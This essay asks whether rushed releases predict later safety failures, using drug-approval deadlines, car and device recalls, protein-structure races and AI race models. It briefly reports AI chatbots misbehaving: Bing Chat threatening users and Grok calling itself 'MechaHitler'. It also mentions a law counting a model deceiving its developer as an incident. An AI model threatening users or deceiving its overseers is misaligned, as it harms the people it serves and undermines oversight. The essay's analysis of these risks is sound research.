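# Do Early Rushed Deployments Predict Later Safety Failures in Competitive Technology Races?

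## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Companies competing to sell a new technology often race to be first, and some release a product before they have finished testing it. If the product then goes wrong, observers tend to infer that the company will rush again when more is at stake. This inference is now common in arguments about artificial intelligence, where a few companies release powerful systems in quick succession and outsiders see little of how they test them.

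In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that was threatening users within days. Soon afterwards Holden Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, warned that far more powerful systems could end up "rushed to customers in a mad dash to capture market share" if attitudes and market dynamics stayed as they were. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The Intercept (2025) quoted a critic who asked how anyone could trust such chatbots in healthcare or the justice system if they could not cope with social media. *If we can’t control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?*, published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, treated the episode as a warning about more powerful AI.

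The same charity, 80,000 Hours, had earlier published a more cautious reading of Bing. *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* called the launch "a little" evidence about how careful large corporations are, and not much evidence about what they would do with a really dangerous system. The author's best guess was that the incentive to be careful grows with the danger, and that Bing was closer to a video game shipped full of bugs than to the reckless release of something that could kill people. Most versions of the inference assume, without saying so, that carelessness with a low-stakes product carries over to a high-stakes one.

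### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument from an early, botched release to later carelessness runs like this:

1. Race pressure, meaning the loss a company expects if a rival beats it to market, leads companies to take shortcuts.
2. A shortcut makes that particular product likelier to fail.
3. A shortcut reveals something lasting about the company, which will affect its later products too.
4. What outsiders can see, such as recalls, incident reports and bad headlines, tracks the shortcuts that companies really took.

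Each of these can be true while the next is false. Pressure may lead a company to drop a check without making the product worse, because the check duplicated another one or would have found nothing. If the missing check did cause a failure, one executive may have set one bad date for one launch, and the company may have become more careful than its rivals afterwards. If the company does habitually cut corners, outsiders may still be unable to tell, since public failures also depend on how many people use a product, how closely journalists examine it and whether the maker admits to problems. In the American car industry, most recalls are voluntary. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, explains that manufacturers usually decide on them before the agency has any involvement. A long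 list of recalls can therefore belong to a company that is good at finding its own defects.

Small doubts about each premise add up. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each of four premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 percent sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### What counts as rushed, and what counts as a failure

A *rushed deployment* is a release made before the developer has finished the checks required by its regulator, its own rules or its own judgment, or one for which those checks were squeezed to meet a date. A *shortcut* is a particular check that someone skipped, shortened or postponed. Speed alone is not a shortcut, since a company that halves its testing time by hiring twice as many testers may not have skipped any checks.

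This is hard for outsiders to judge, because they usually know the dates but not the checks. Microsoft (2023) stated that before releasing the new Bing it had adopted state-of-the-art methods to identify, measure and mitigate harms. GBH (2023), the Boston public broadcaster, reported critics' view that Microsoft may not have studied long conversations deeply enough. Both could be right, in which case whether Microsoft took a shortcut depends on whether its own rules required testing long conversations. 80,000 Hours also suggested possible causes besides hurry, including poor communication between Microsoft and OpenAI, which built the underlying model, and complications from Microsoft's technical requirements.

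A *safety failure* is harm, or a defect able to cause harm, that becomes known after release. U.S. car regulation distinguishes safety defects from other defects fairly clearly. The U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety in terms of "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury, and NHTSA counts a steering component that breaks suddenly as a safety defect, but not a faulty radio or a rusty body panel. An *incident* is a publicly known event in which a product, on sale or under test, did harm or nearly did. A safety failure can become known without an incident, as when a maker recalls a car for a dangerous defect before anyone has had an accident.

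*Product-level prediction* is the claim that a rushed product is more likely to fail later. *Company-level prediction* is the claim that a company which rushed one product will be less safe with later ones. If a regulator approves a drug in a hurry and the drug later proves dangerous, that supports the product-level claim. Testing the company-level claim would require looking at the same company's next drug.

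### Forecasting trouble without causing it

A sign can forecast trouble without causing it. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, and dark clouds are a good guide to that.

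They put the difference into one equation. Let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the thing to decide (dance or umbrella), and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision. An umbrella's benefit depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is how much the decision changes the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. It is zero for the umbrella, which does not affect the weather. The rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

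A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI lab's next system has an umbrella problem because it only needs to predict failures. A rushed launch can be a useful warning even if the rush did no damage itself. For example, the lab may have too few safety staff, which leads to both the unfinished checks and the later failures. A regulator deciding whether to impose a minimum testing period has a rain-dance problem because it needs to know whether more testing time would prevent failures. If the real cause is too few staff, they may miss the same faults even with an extra month.

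A model that explains failures also may not predict them well. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers often assume a model that explains an outcome well must also predict it well, and demonstrates that a "wrong" model can sometimes predict better than the correct one. Even if we proved that shortcuts cause failures, we still wouldn't know how well they predict the next one.

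### Base rates, odds ratios and likelihood ratios

Take 100 invented products. Their makers rushed 30 of them, and 20 of the 100 later failed.

| | Failed later | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Not rushed | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *base rate* is how common an outcome is before anyone considers the particular evidence. Here it is 20 in 100.

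The *odds ratio* compares the odds of failure in the two groups. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the odds of failure are 10 to 20 (0.5) for rushed products and 10 to 60 (about 0.17) for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3. A rushed product is about 2.3 times as likely to fail, not three times, because the chances of failure are 33 percent and 14 percent. The odds ratio and the ratio of chances are close when the outcome is rare, but Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, warn that the gap can become substantial once the outcome happens more than 10 percent of the time.

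The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Half of the failed products had been rushed (10 of 20), against a quarter of the sound ones (20 of 80), so the likelihood ratio of a rush is 0.50 / 0.25 = 2. Bayes' rule then gives the updated odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before we know whether a product was rushed, its odds of failure are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Learning that it was rushed multiplies those odds by 2, to 0.5, which is a probability of one in three. This matches the table, where 10 of the 30 rushed products failed.

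If the likelihood ratio stays at 2 and the base rate drops to 2 failures in 100, a rush still doubles the odds of failure, but a rushed product has only about a 4 percent chance of failing. Predicting that every rushed product will fail would then be wrong about 96 times in 100.

Doctors face the same problem when they interpret test results. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) uses the example of a blood test for prostate cancer whose positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10.3, much higher than the invented ratio of 2. For an 80-year-old man with an assumed 80 percent chance of cancer before the test, a positive result raises the chance to about 98 percent. For a 25-year-old who starts at 0.5 percent, the same result leaves the chance below 5 percent.

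A large odds ratio doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues, 2009) examines how well a yes-or-no genetic marker can separate people with a disease from people without it. A marker with an odds ratio of 1.5 that catches 80 percent of true cases would also wrongly flag about 73 percent of healthy people. At the same detection rate, a marker with an odds ratio of 10 would wrongly flag 29 percent, and one with an odds ratio of 50 would wrongly flag 7 percent. The same arithmetic applies if the marker is a rushed launch and the disease is a safety failure. An odds ratio of 1.5 or 2 might therefore be nearly useless for judging a single product, even if it matters a good deal to a regulator overseeing thousands.

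For company-level prediction, the hypothesis becomes "this company is careless", and the likelihood ratio compares how often careless companies rush with how often careful ones do. The premise about race pressure is then in tension with the premise about lasting traits. If a race is fierce enough that careful companies rush nearly as often as careless ones, the ratio falls towards 1 and a rushed release is almost no evidence of which kind of company made it. There might still be good reason to expect more trouble from every company in the race. Karnofsky's warning is mostly of this sort, because it depends on market dynamics staying the same and could come true through a failure at a company other than the one that rushed.

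### Why drugs and cars, and where they differ from AI

Calculating any of these numbers requires a long list of products, a record of which ones failed, and several companies to compare. All three are available for drugs and cars. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of dated approvals, safety warnings and withdrawals. Car recalls under federal law date back to 1966 and covered more than 390 million vehicles over the next half-century, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA staff also weigh complaints against the number of vehicles made and their years on the road. This roughly adjusts for *exposure*, meaning how much people use a product and so how many chances it has to fail.

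AI has nothing comparable yet. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time. The inference can therefore be tested properly with drugs and cars, although the results may not transfer to AI. Even the accuracy of medical tests varies between populations. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies in which tests gave more false alarms where the disease was more common. A likelihood ratio from the drug industry could change at least as much when applied to AI.

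Industries differ in who decides on a release. A new drug needs FDA approval before it goes on sale, so a hurried approval may reflect the agency's schedule more than the company's habits. Drug approvals are therefore better evidence about products than about companies. Cars are closer to AI in this respect, because manufacturers certify their own compliance with NHTSA standards and the agency does not approve vehicles. *Certified Safe* (2024) urged governments to consider an approval system for the most advanced AI models, which was then only a proposal.

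Product cycles also differ. Drugs and car models take years to develop, and in a recall a carmaker must write to every registered owner and then repair, replace or refund the vehicle. xAI dealt with the Grok episode within 16 hours by reverting to an earlier version, according to 80,000 Hours. A company that can undo a release that fast has less reason to wait, at least where the harm is reversible, so the same haste may be weaker evidence of carelessness in software than in medicine. AI developers also replace their models quickly, and each new model may have capabilities its predecessor lacked. A forecast about a lab's next system therefore requires more extrapolation than one about a carmaker's next car.

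Testing the claim also requires deciding what counts as a safety failure. Car law has a working definition of a safety defect, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm has to occur. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes "near harm". The definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm, and the European Union's AI Act mostly does too. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, includes some cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people.

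## Why competition leads developers to cut corners

The premise that race pressure leads to shortcuts rests on a trade-off that is easy to write down. A developer can keep testing a product, which makes it better, or release it now, before a rival takes the market. Let m be the months of testing, Q(m) the quality the product has reached by then, and λ the rate at which the rival might finish. A λ of 1/12 means that the rival takes twelve months on average, and the chance that it still hasn't finished by month m is e^(−λm). If only the winner earns anything, the developer's expected reward is

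Q(m) × e^(−λm)

This is largest when

Q′(m) / Q(m) = λ

The left-hand side is the proportion by which a little more testing would improve the product, and the right-hand side is the risk of losing the race in that time. Testing is worthwhile at first because the improvements are large. The improvements shrink as testing continues, and the developer should stop once they no longer outweigh the risk.

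Suppose quality follows Q = m/(m + 1), an invented curve that rises quickly and then flattens just below 1. Then Q′/Q equals 1/(m(m + 1)), so the developer stops when m(m + 1) = 1/λ. It tests for three months and releases at a quality of 0.75 if its rival needs twelve months on average (λ = 1/12), but tests for one month and releases at 0.5 if the rival needs two months on average (λ = 1/2). Testing for three months in the faster race would lower its expected reward from 0.30 to 0.17.

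This illustration is simplified. Second place is usually worth something, and extra months of testing don't always reveal faults. The developer here also never pays for harm its product causes after release. If it did, it would have a reason to test longer.

### A race with measurable quality

This is hard to test on companies because outsiders seldom know how good a product would have been with more time. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) instead studies structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional shape of a protein. They grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a model of the atoms to the results. More time can produce better crystals and a better fit. They then upload the structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure with the same software. Hill and Stein combined three of these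 scores into one quality index: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data held back from the fitting, and how many parts of the protein bend at implausible angles.

Their model extends the testing-time trade-off by giving the runner-up some of the credit and letting scientists choose how much to invest in starting a project. Important projects attract more investment and therefore more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will spend the least time on the most important proteins. The pressure to rush is greater when the winner takes a larger share of the credit or when rivals tend to start at about the same time.

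Hill and Stein measured importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before anyone had solved it. Among about 16,000 structures from university and industry laboratories, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure with proteins at the 10th. Two teams were about 60 percent more likely to race to solve a high-potential protein. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly enough to move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

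The greater difficulty of solving important proteins seems to explain only a small part of the quality gap. Adjusting for protein size, a fair guide to difficulty, shrank the gap by only about 10 percent. Hill and Stein also compared these laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. Those teams published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, against more than four-fifths for everyone else, so they had less reason to fear a rival. Their quality dropped less on important proteins, by about 0.4 standard deviations, whereas difficulty alone should have caused an equal drop in both groups. Hill and Stein prefer this figure as their estimate of competition's effect, but think it is probably too low because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too.

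The structural-genomics groups were also more than a year faster on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper. Their work was about as good as everyone else's on the least important proteins and better on the most important ones.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly assigned the level of competition. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. Some were told that the chance of another team working on the same project was above 90 percent, and others that it was below 10 percent. Those facing a likely rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned fewer quality checks, but an index of six checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing computer code, fell by only 3.4 percent. The drop was between 5 and 10 percent for repeating the main experiments or running additional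 ones. When Hill and Stein extended the survey to other fields, with more than 8,000 responses in total, ten of the eleven estimates again indicated fewer checks under competition.

The scientists were answering questions about imaginary projects, and they may be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check. If their answers are accurate, the structural biologists would cut about a third of the time but only a small fraction of the checks. An outsider who sees a shortened schedule could easily overestimate how much testing a team has dropped.

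When other scientists later solved the same proteins again, their versions closed about 75 percent of the quality gap between the original structures and what structural-genomics groups would probably have produced. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Improving a structure usually means running the whole experiment again, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total.

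All this is good evidence that competition makes people rush and do worse work. It is weaker evidence about safety failures, since a low-quality protein structure does not hurt anyone directly and another team can replace it.

### When both rivals skip the tests

In the testing-time model, the rival is an outside hazard that doesn't respond to what the developer does. Real rivals face the same choice as the developer and may rush because they expect the developer to rush. *I Don't "Recall"* (Kim, Koenigsberg and Ofek, 2022) models this as a game between firms that each have a new product ready. A firm can launch immediately or first run quality tests, which rule out defects but delay the launch. If it launches without testing and a recall follows, it pays for the recall and its reputation suffers.

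They show that competition can push both firms to skip testing even though both would earn more if they had committed to testing. An invented set of profits illustrates how this can happen (firm A's profit comes first in each pair):

| | B tests | B launches untested |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A launches untested | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If firm B tests, firm A earns 8 by launching untested and 6 by testing. If B launches untested, A earns 4 by doing the same and 2 by testing. A therefore does better by skipping the tests whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both launch untested and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 6 each by testing. This can happen even if neither firm is careless, and one firm can't prevent it by testing alone, because the other still earns more by launching untested.

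Firms delay when the expected cost of a recall outweighs the benefit of launching first. In the table, both firms will test if recalls take a further 3 off the profit of any firm that launches untested. Kim and colleagues find that the temptation to skip testing grows and then shrinks as customers become more varied, so firms are most willing to delay when customers are either very alike or very different.

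Regulators cannot always stop firms from rushing by making recalls more painful. Kim and colleagues find that when a rival might go bankrupt, harsher consequences can make firms more willing to launch untested products. One explanation is that a ruinous recall could remove a competitor and leave its customers to the survivor, which makes launching untested more attractive to a firm that expects to be lucky.

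### How firms respond to a rival's recall

Makers of medical devices seem to treat a rival's recall as an opportunity. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) studied American device makers from 2003 to 2015, using 16,456 submissions to the FDA for devices similar to existing ones and 191 for major new devices. It tested whether the time between a firm's submissions changed with the number of recalls that the firm and its competitors had had in the previous two years.

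Guidant, for example, recalled several of its best-selling implantable defibrillators in 2005 after patients died. It did not submit another new defibrillator for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new ones in rapid succession.

Stern's *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, a later version of the research, reports that a single recall delayed a firm's own next product by up to 43 days. Competitors' recalls sped up only publicly traded firms and firms with a broad range of products. For these firms, a one-standard-deviation rise in competitors' recalls brought the next submission forward by more than two weeks.

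Firms probably slow down after a recall because the people who would have been developing the next device are busy dealing with the last one. The delay is less likely to reflect greater care, since Stern found no evidence that submission times after recalls predicted the quality of later products.

The same result counts against treating speed as a warning sign, because some firms hurried to exploit a rival's trouble with no detectable drop in quality. They may have moved staff and money to the new device without dropping any tests, which would fit with the finding that only certain kinds of firm sped up. The FDA also reviews these devices before they go on sale and may have caught some of the worst shortcuts. The quality analysis was secondary to the main study, though, so it could have missed a small effect.

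### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI and examines what makes such a race more dangerous. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, so when μ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The model also includes enmity, e, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

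Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

s = μ / (e × n)

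with s capped at 1. Teams take more risks when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when skill counts for less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
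| Their own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge about skill increases danger because teams can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. If every team's skill is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it has to take risks when another team is close behind. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own, although public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

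More teams usually raise the chance of disaster, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

More recent theory supports the result about the number of rivals but complicates the one about knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, finds that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms choosing how fast to advance, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, probably because neither can check whether the other is holding back. Secrecy may therefore reduce risk in a single all-out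 race but increase it where rivals would otherwise restrain each other.

### Situation or character

In all these models, a developer's decision to rush or wait depends on its situation: how close the rivals are, how much the winner takes and how bad a failure would be. A shortcut may therefore be better evidence about the race than about the company. The models can't establish this on their own, because Hill and Stein give their two scientists identical preferences and Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so neither model allows some developers to be more careless by disposition than others.

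Many lead researchers in the protein data worked on both important and unimportant proteins, so Hill and Stein could compare each researcher's projects with one another. They found that the same person did lower-quality work on the important proteins. The quality gap in this comparison was still about half a standard deviation, down from 0.7, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. Most of the quality gap therefore doesn't come from careless people choosing the most competitive projects.

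But researchers also differed from each other. The analysis accounted for 7 percent of the variation in quality, and for 48 percent once each lead researcher was given a separate baseline. Part of that rise is automatic, since adding so many terms always improves the fit, and part may reflect better equipment or easier specialities. Lasting differences in care could still account for much of the rise.

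*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found signs of both influences in a game. Paired participants chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned the player more right away, but it raised that player's chance of a setback at the end. Both preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and neither did a player's general appetite for risk.

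The 338 players in the main analysis were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, though the evidence for this was statistically fragile. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round, before they had anything to react to, also chose it more often later. This gives some support to the idea that an early shortcut predicts later ones, but the effect was only borderline in the most detailed version of the analysis. A first move may also reflect a player's strategy more than any lasting trait.

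The invented testing curve can show how situation and character combine. Suppose that one developer cares more about quality than another, so that its reward rises with the square of Q. Its stopping rule becomes 2Q′/Q = λ, and the two developers would test for these lengths of time:

| | Slow race (λ = 1/12) | Fast race (λ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary developer | 3.0 months | 1.0 month |
| Careful developer | 4.4 months | 1.6 months |

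The careful developer tests longer than the ordinary one in either race. But the careful developer in the fast race tests only about half as long as the ordinary developer in the slow race, so an outsider comparing those two would think the careful developer was the careless one. Comparing companies under similar pressure is fairer, as is watching what one company does when the pressure changes.

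## Drugs approved just before a deadline

Outsiders can seldom tell which products were rushed. American drugs are an exception, because the FDA has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since the early 1990s, and public records show which ones it approved just before a deadline.

The deadlines come from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a bargain between Congress, the FDA and the drug industry. Companies pay the agency fees, which it spends on more reviewers, and in return it aims to decide on 90 percent of applications by a target date. The first targets were 12 months for a standard drug and 6 months for a priority drug, one that treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy or improves significantly on existing treatments. In 1997 the standard target fell to 10 months.

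No law obliges the FDA to meet these dates, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the agency had good reason to keep its side of the agreement, because by 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million a year it spent on reviewing new drugs, according to the same outlet's *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. AgencyIQ's *CDER’s latest novel drug approvals report* found that the FDA's drug centre met at least 95 percent of its target dates for new drugs in every year of the decade before 2023.

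*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines how the deadlines changed the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, it estimates the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still awaiting approval. Among priority drugs submitted after the law, this chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and almost twelve times as high as in month eight. Before the law, the chance had been lower in month six than in either of those months. Approvals of standard drugs peaked in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months and in month 10 after it moved to 10.

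Reviewers were clearly working to meet the deadline. That alone does not mean they reviewed the drugs badly, since many people do a job properly and still finish it on the day it is due.

### The original finding

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, tracked 313 new drugs on the market. They counted 97 as *deadline approvals*, meaning the FDA approved them in the last two months before its target date. The FDA approved the other 216 either earlier or after the deadline. The researchers then checked which drugs left the market for safety reasons and which later received a *boxed warning*, the most serious safety warning on an American drug label.

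| | Withdrawn | Withdrawn or boxed warning | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline approvals | 7 | 14 | 83 | 97 |
| Other approvals | 4 | 7 | 209 | 216 |
| All | 11 | 21 | 292 | 313 |

The odds ratio for withdrawal was 5.5 (4.1 when calculated from the raw counts). Because there were only 11 withdrawals, the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, and the data were compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds to a very large one. In Vivo Blog (2008), which covers the drug industry, reported an odds ratio of 4.4 for boxed warnings.

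A less noticed result was that the total length of a review did not predict safety problems, so they had no evidence that quickly reviewed drugs were more dangerous than slowly reviewed ones. The problems were concentrated among drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline, whether the deadline was 6 or 12 months. This supports distinguishing speed from shortcuts, since an agency with a fixed date and an unfinished review must either skip some of the work or miss the deadline.

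Downing and colleagues (2017) found a similar contrast in another set of about 220 drugs, using a broader definition of a safety event. According to HealthDay, safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near the deadline, but 0.46 times as frequent among those the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. A likely reason is that reviewers can approve a straightforward drug quickly but take longer over a doubtful one, so a long review may reflect concerns about the drug as much as careful reviewing. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reported an analysis of 260 newer treatments in which reviews of more than 400 days were associated with earlier safety actions after approval.

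The evidence on review length is mixed. *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals* cites earlier research linking shorter reviews to more safety actions. But an outsider who judged haste only by the length of the review would have picked out the wrong drugs in Downing's data.

### How well a deadline approval predicts trouble

In the original table, 21 of the 313 drugs (6.7 percent) were withdrawn or received a boxed warning. Among the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 of 97 (14 percent) did, about twice the overall rate.

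Of the 21 troubled drugs, 14 (67 percent) were approved just before a deadline, compared with 83 of the 292 other drugs (28 percent). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.667 / 0.284, or about 2.3. Ignoring when the FDA approved a drug, its odds of trouble are 21 to 292, or 0.072. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of about 0.17 for drugs approved just before a deadline, which matches the 14 to 83 in the table.

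Predicting trouble for every drug approved just before a deadline would have correctly identified 14 of the 21 troubled drugs. It would also have wrongly flagged 83 others, so 86 percent of the predictions would have been wrong.

The difference could still matter to the FDA. If the drugs approved just before a deadline had had safety problems only as often as the other drugs did, about 3 of the 97 would have been affected instead of 14. About 11 fewer dangerous or badly labelled drugs would be a large gain for public health, provided that the deadline caused the difference and the drugs were not already riskier when they reached it.

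### The FDA's objections and the corrected figures

The FDA disputed the numbers within days. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said at an industry meeting that the agency had tried and failed to confirm them. In Vivo Blog quoted him as saying, "The numbers we have gotten are considerably different." FiercePharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* also reported his remark that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the published data, fewer than a third of approvals came in the last two months before the deadline, so the two sides seem to have classified the drugs differently. FDA officials also pointed out that they had recently allowed managers to miss a deadline where necessary.

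Carpenter published a correction that summer in the journal's letters pages, beside a letter from the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings" but said that the FDA had itself missed "a whole bunch", KFF Health News reported. In the corrected data, 15 percent of 88 deadline approvals were withdrawn or received a boxed warning, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. FiercePharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* also reported that the rates were 20 percent and 9.7 percent when the data were extended through 2007. It said that the FDA's own records showed no statistically significant difference.

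The worked example can be redone with these rates:

| Version | Deadline approvals in trouble | Other drugs in trouble | Odds ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 3% | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Corrected | 15% | 5% | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The odds ratios are calculated directly from the rates, without adjusting for other differences between the drugs. The last likelihood ratio is based on the assumption that deadline approvals were still 28 percent of the total.

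After the correction, the base rate rises to just under 8 percent, and deadline approvals account for a little over half of the troubled drugs, down from two-thirds. The likelihood ratio hardly changes. Predicting trouble for every deadline approval would still be wrong 85 percent of the time.

The extension weakens the result more than the correction did. The rate for other drugs almost doubled, while the rate for deadline approvals rose by only a third. Part of the early gap may have arisen because problems were found sooner in the deadline group. Safety problems often take years to appear, and the median delay in Downing's data was 4.2 years. The early gap may also have been due to chance, since a striking result based on 21 drugs with safety problems is likely to shrink as more data arrive.

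### The second round

The 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues was more careful. It covered 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the drug's priority status, the year of its application, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease, and how many drugs its maker had previously had approved. The odds ratio for deadline approvals was 3.27 for a boxed warning and 6.92 for withdrawal. The standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32. Deadline approvals also had more safety alerts. Their makers were not more likely, by a statistically significant margin, to discontinue a particular dosage form.

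They also compared deadline approvals only with other drugs that resembled them on measured characteristics, a method called matching. Estimates varied with the method, but none of their checks produced a significant result in the opposite direction. They acknowledged that matching can't remove differences that nobody measured.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. Such variables affect both when the FDA approves a drug and whether the drug later causes harm, which makes the two look connected. When they cleaned the data and added plausible confounders, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

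A few errors could do this. Suppose two of the seven withdrawn deadline drugs in the original table had the wrong dates and belonged in the other group. Withdrawals would then be 5 of 95 against 6 of 218, and the raw odds ratio would fall from 4.1 to about 2. Both sides could be partly right. A real effect of moderate size would easily lose significance in data this thin, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the effect is zero. Both sides also had a stake in the answer, since Nardinelli worked for the agency under criticism and Carpenter was defending his own earlier result.

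The missing confounder could be how widely doctors prescribe a drug. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, again including Nardinelli, found that drugs with more early prescriptions were more likely to receive a boxed warning. A rare side effect is more likely to be detected when more patients take the drug. The main model in the 2012 paper doesn't include prescriptions, so if the FDA tried harder to meet its deadline for drugs that many patients were waiting for, some of the apparent deadline effect would be due to wider use.

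Begosh and colleagues also found no significant difference in boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law, and took this as evidence that the law had not compromised safety. This is a weak test of the deadline effect. Suppose the law raised the rate of safety problems from 5 to 15 percent, but only for the 28 percent of drugs approved near a deadline. The rate for all drugs would rise to less than 8 percent, which would be hard to detect with a few hundred drugs. Their result does make it unlikely that faster review made drugs in general much more dangerous.

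FDA officials Schick, Miller and colleagues later re-examined the question in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), looking for easily counted factors during a review that would predict later safety problems. They found two useful predictors, priority review and a boxed warning at approval. Drugs approved with a boxed warning were nearly four times as likely to get another one later, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Most of the other factors did not predict anything. They concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee, and therefore avoid, these problems with the data they currently have.

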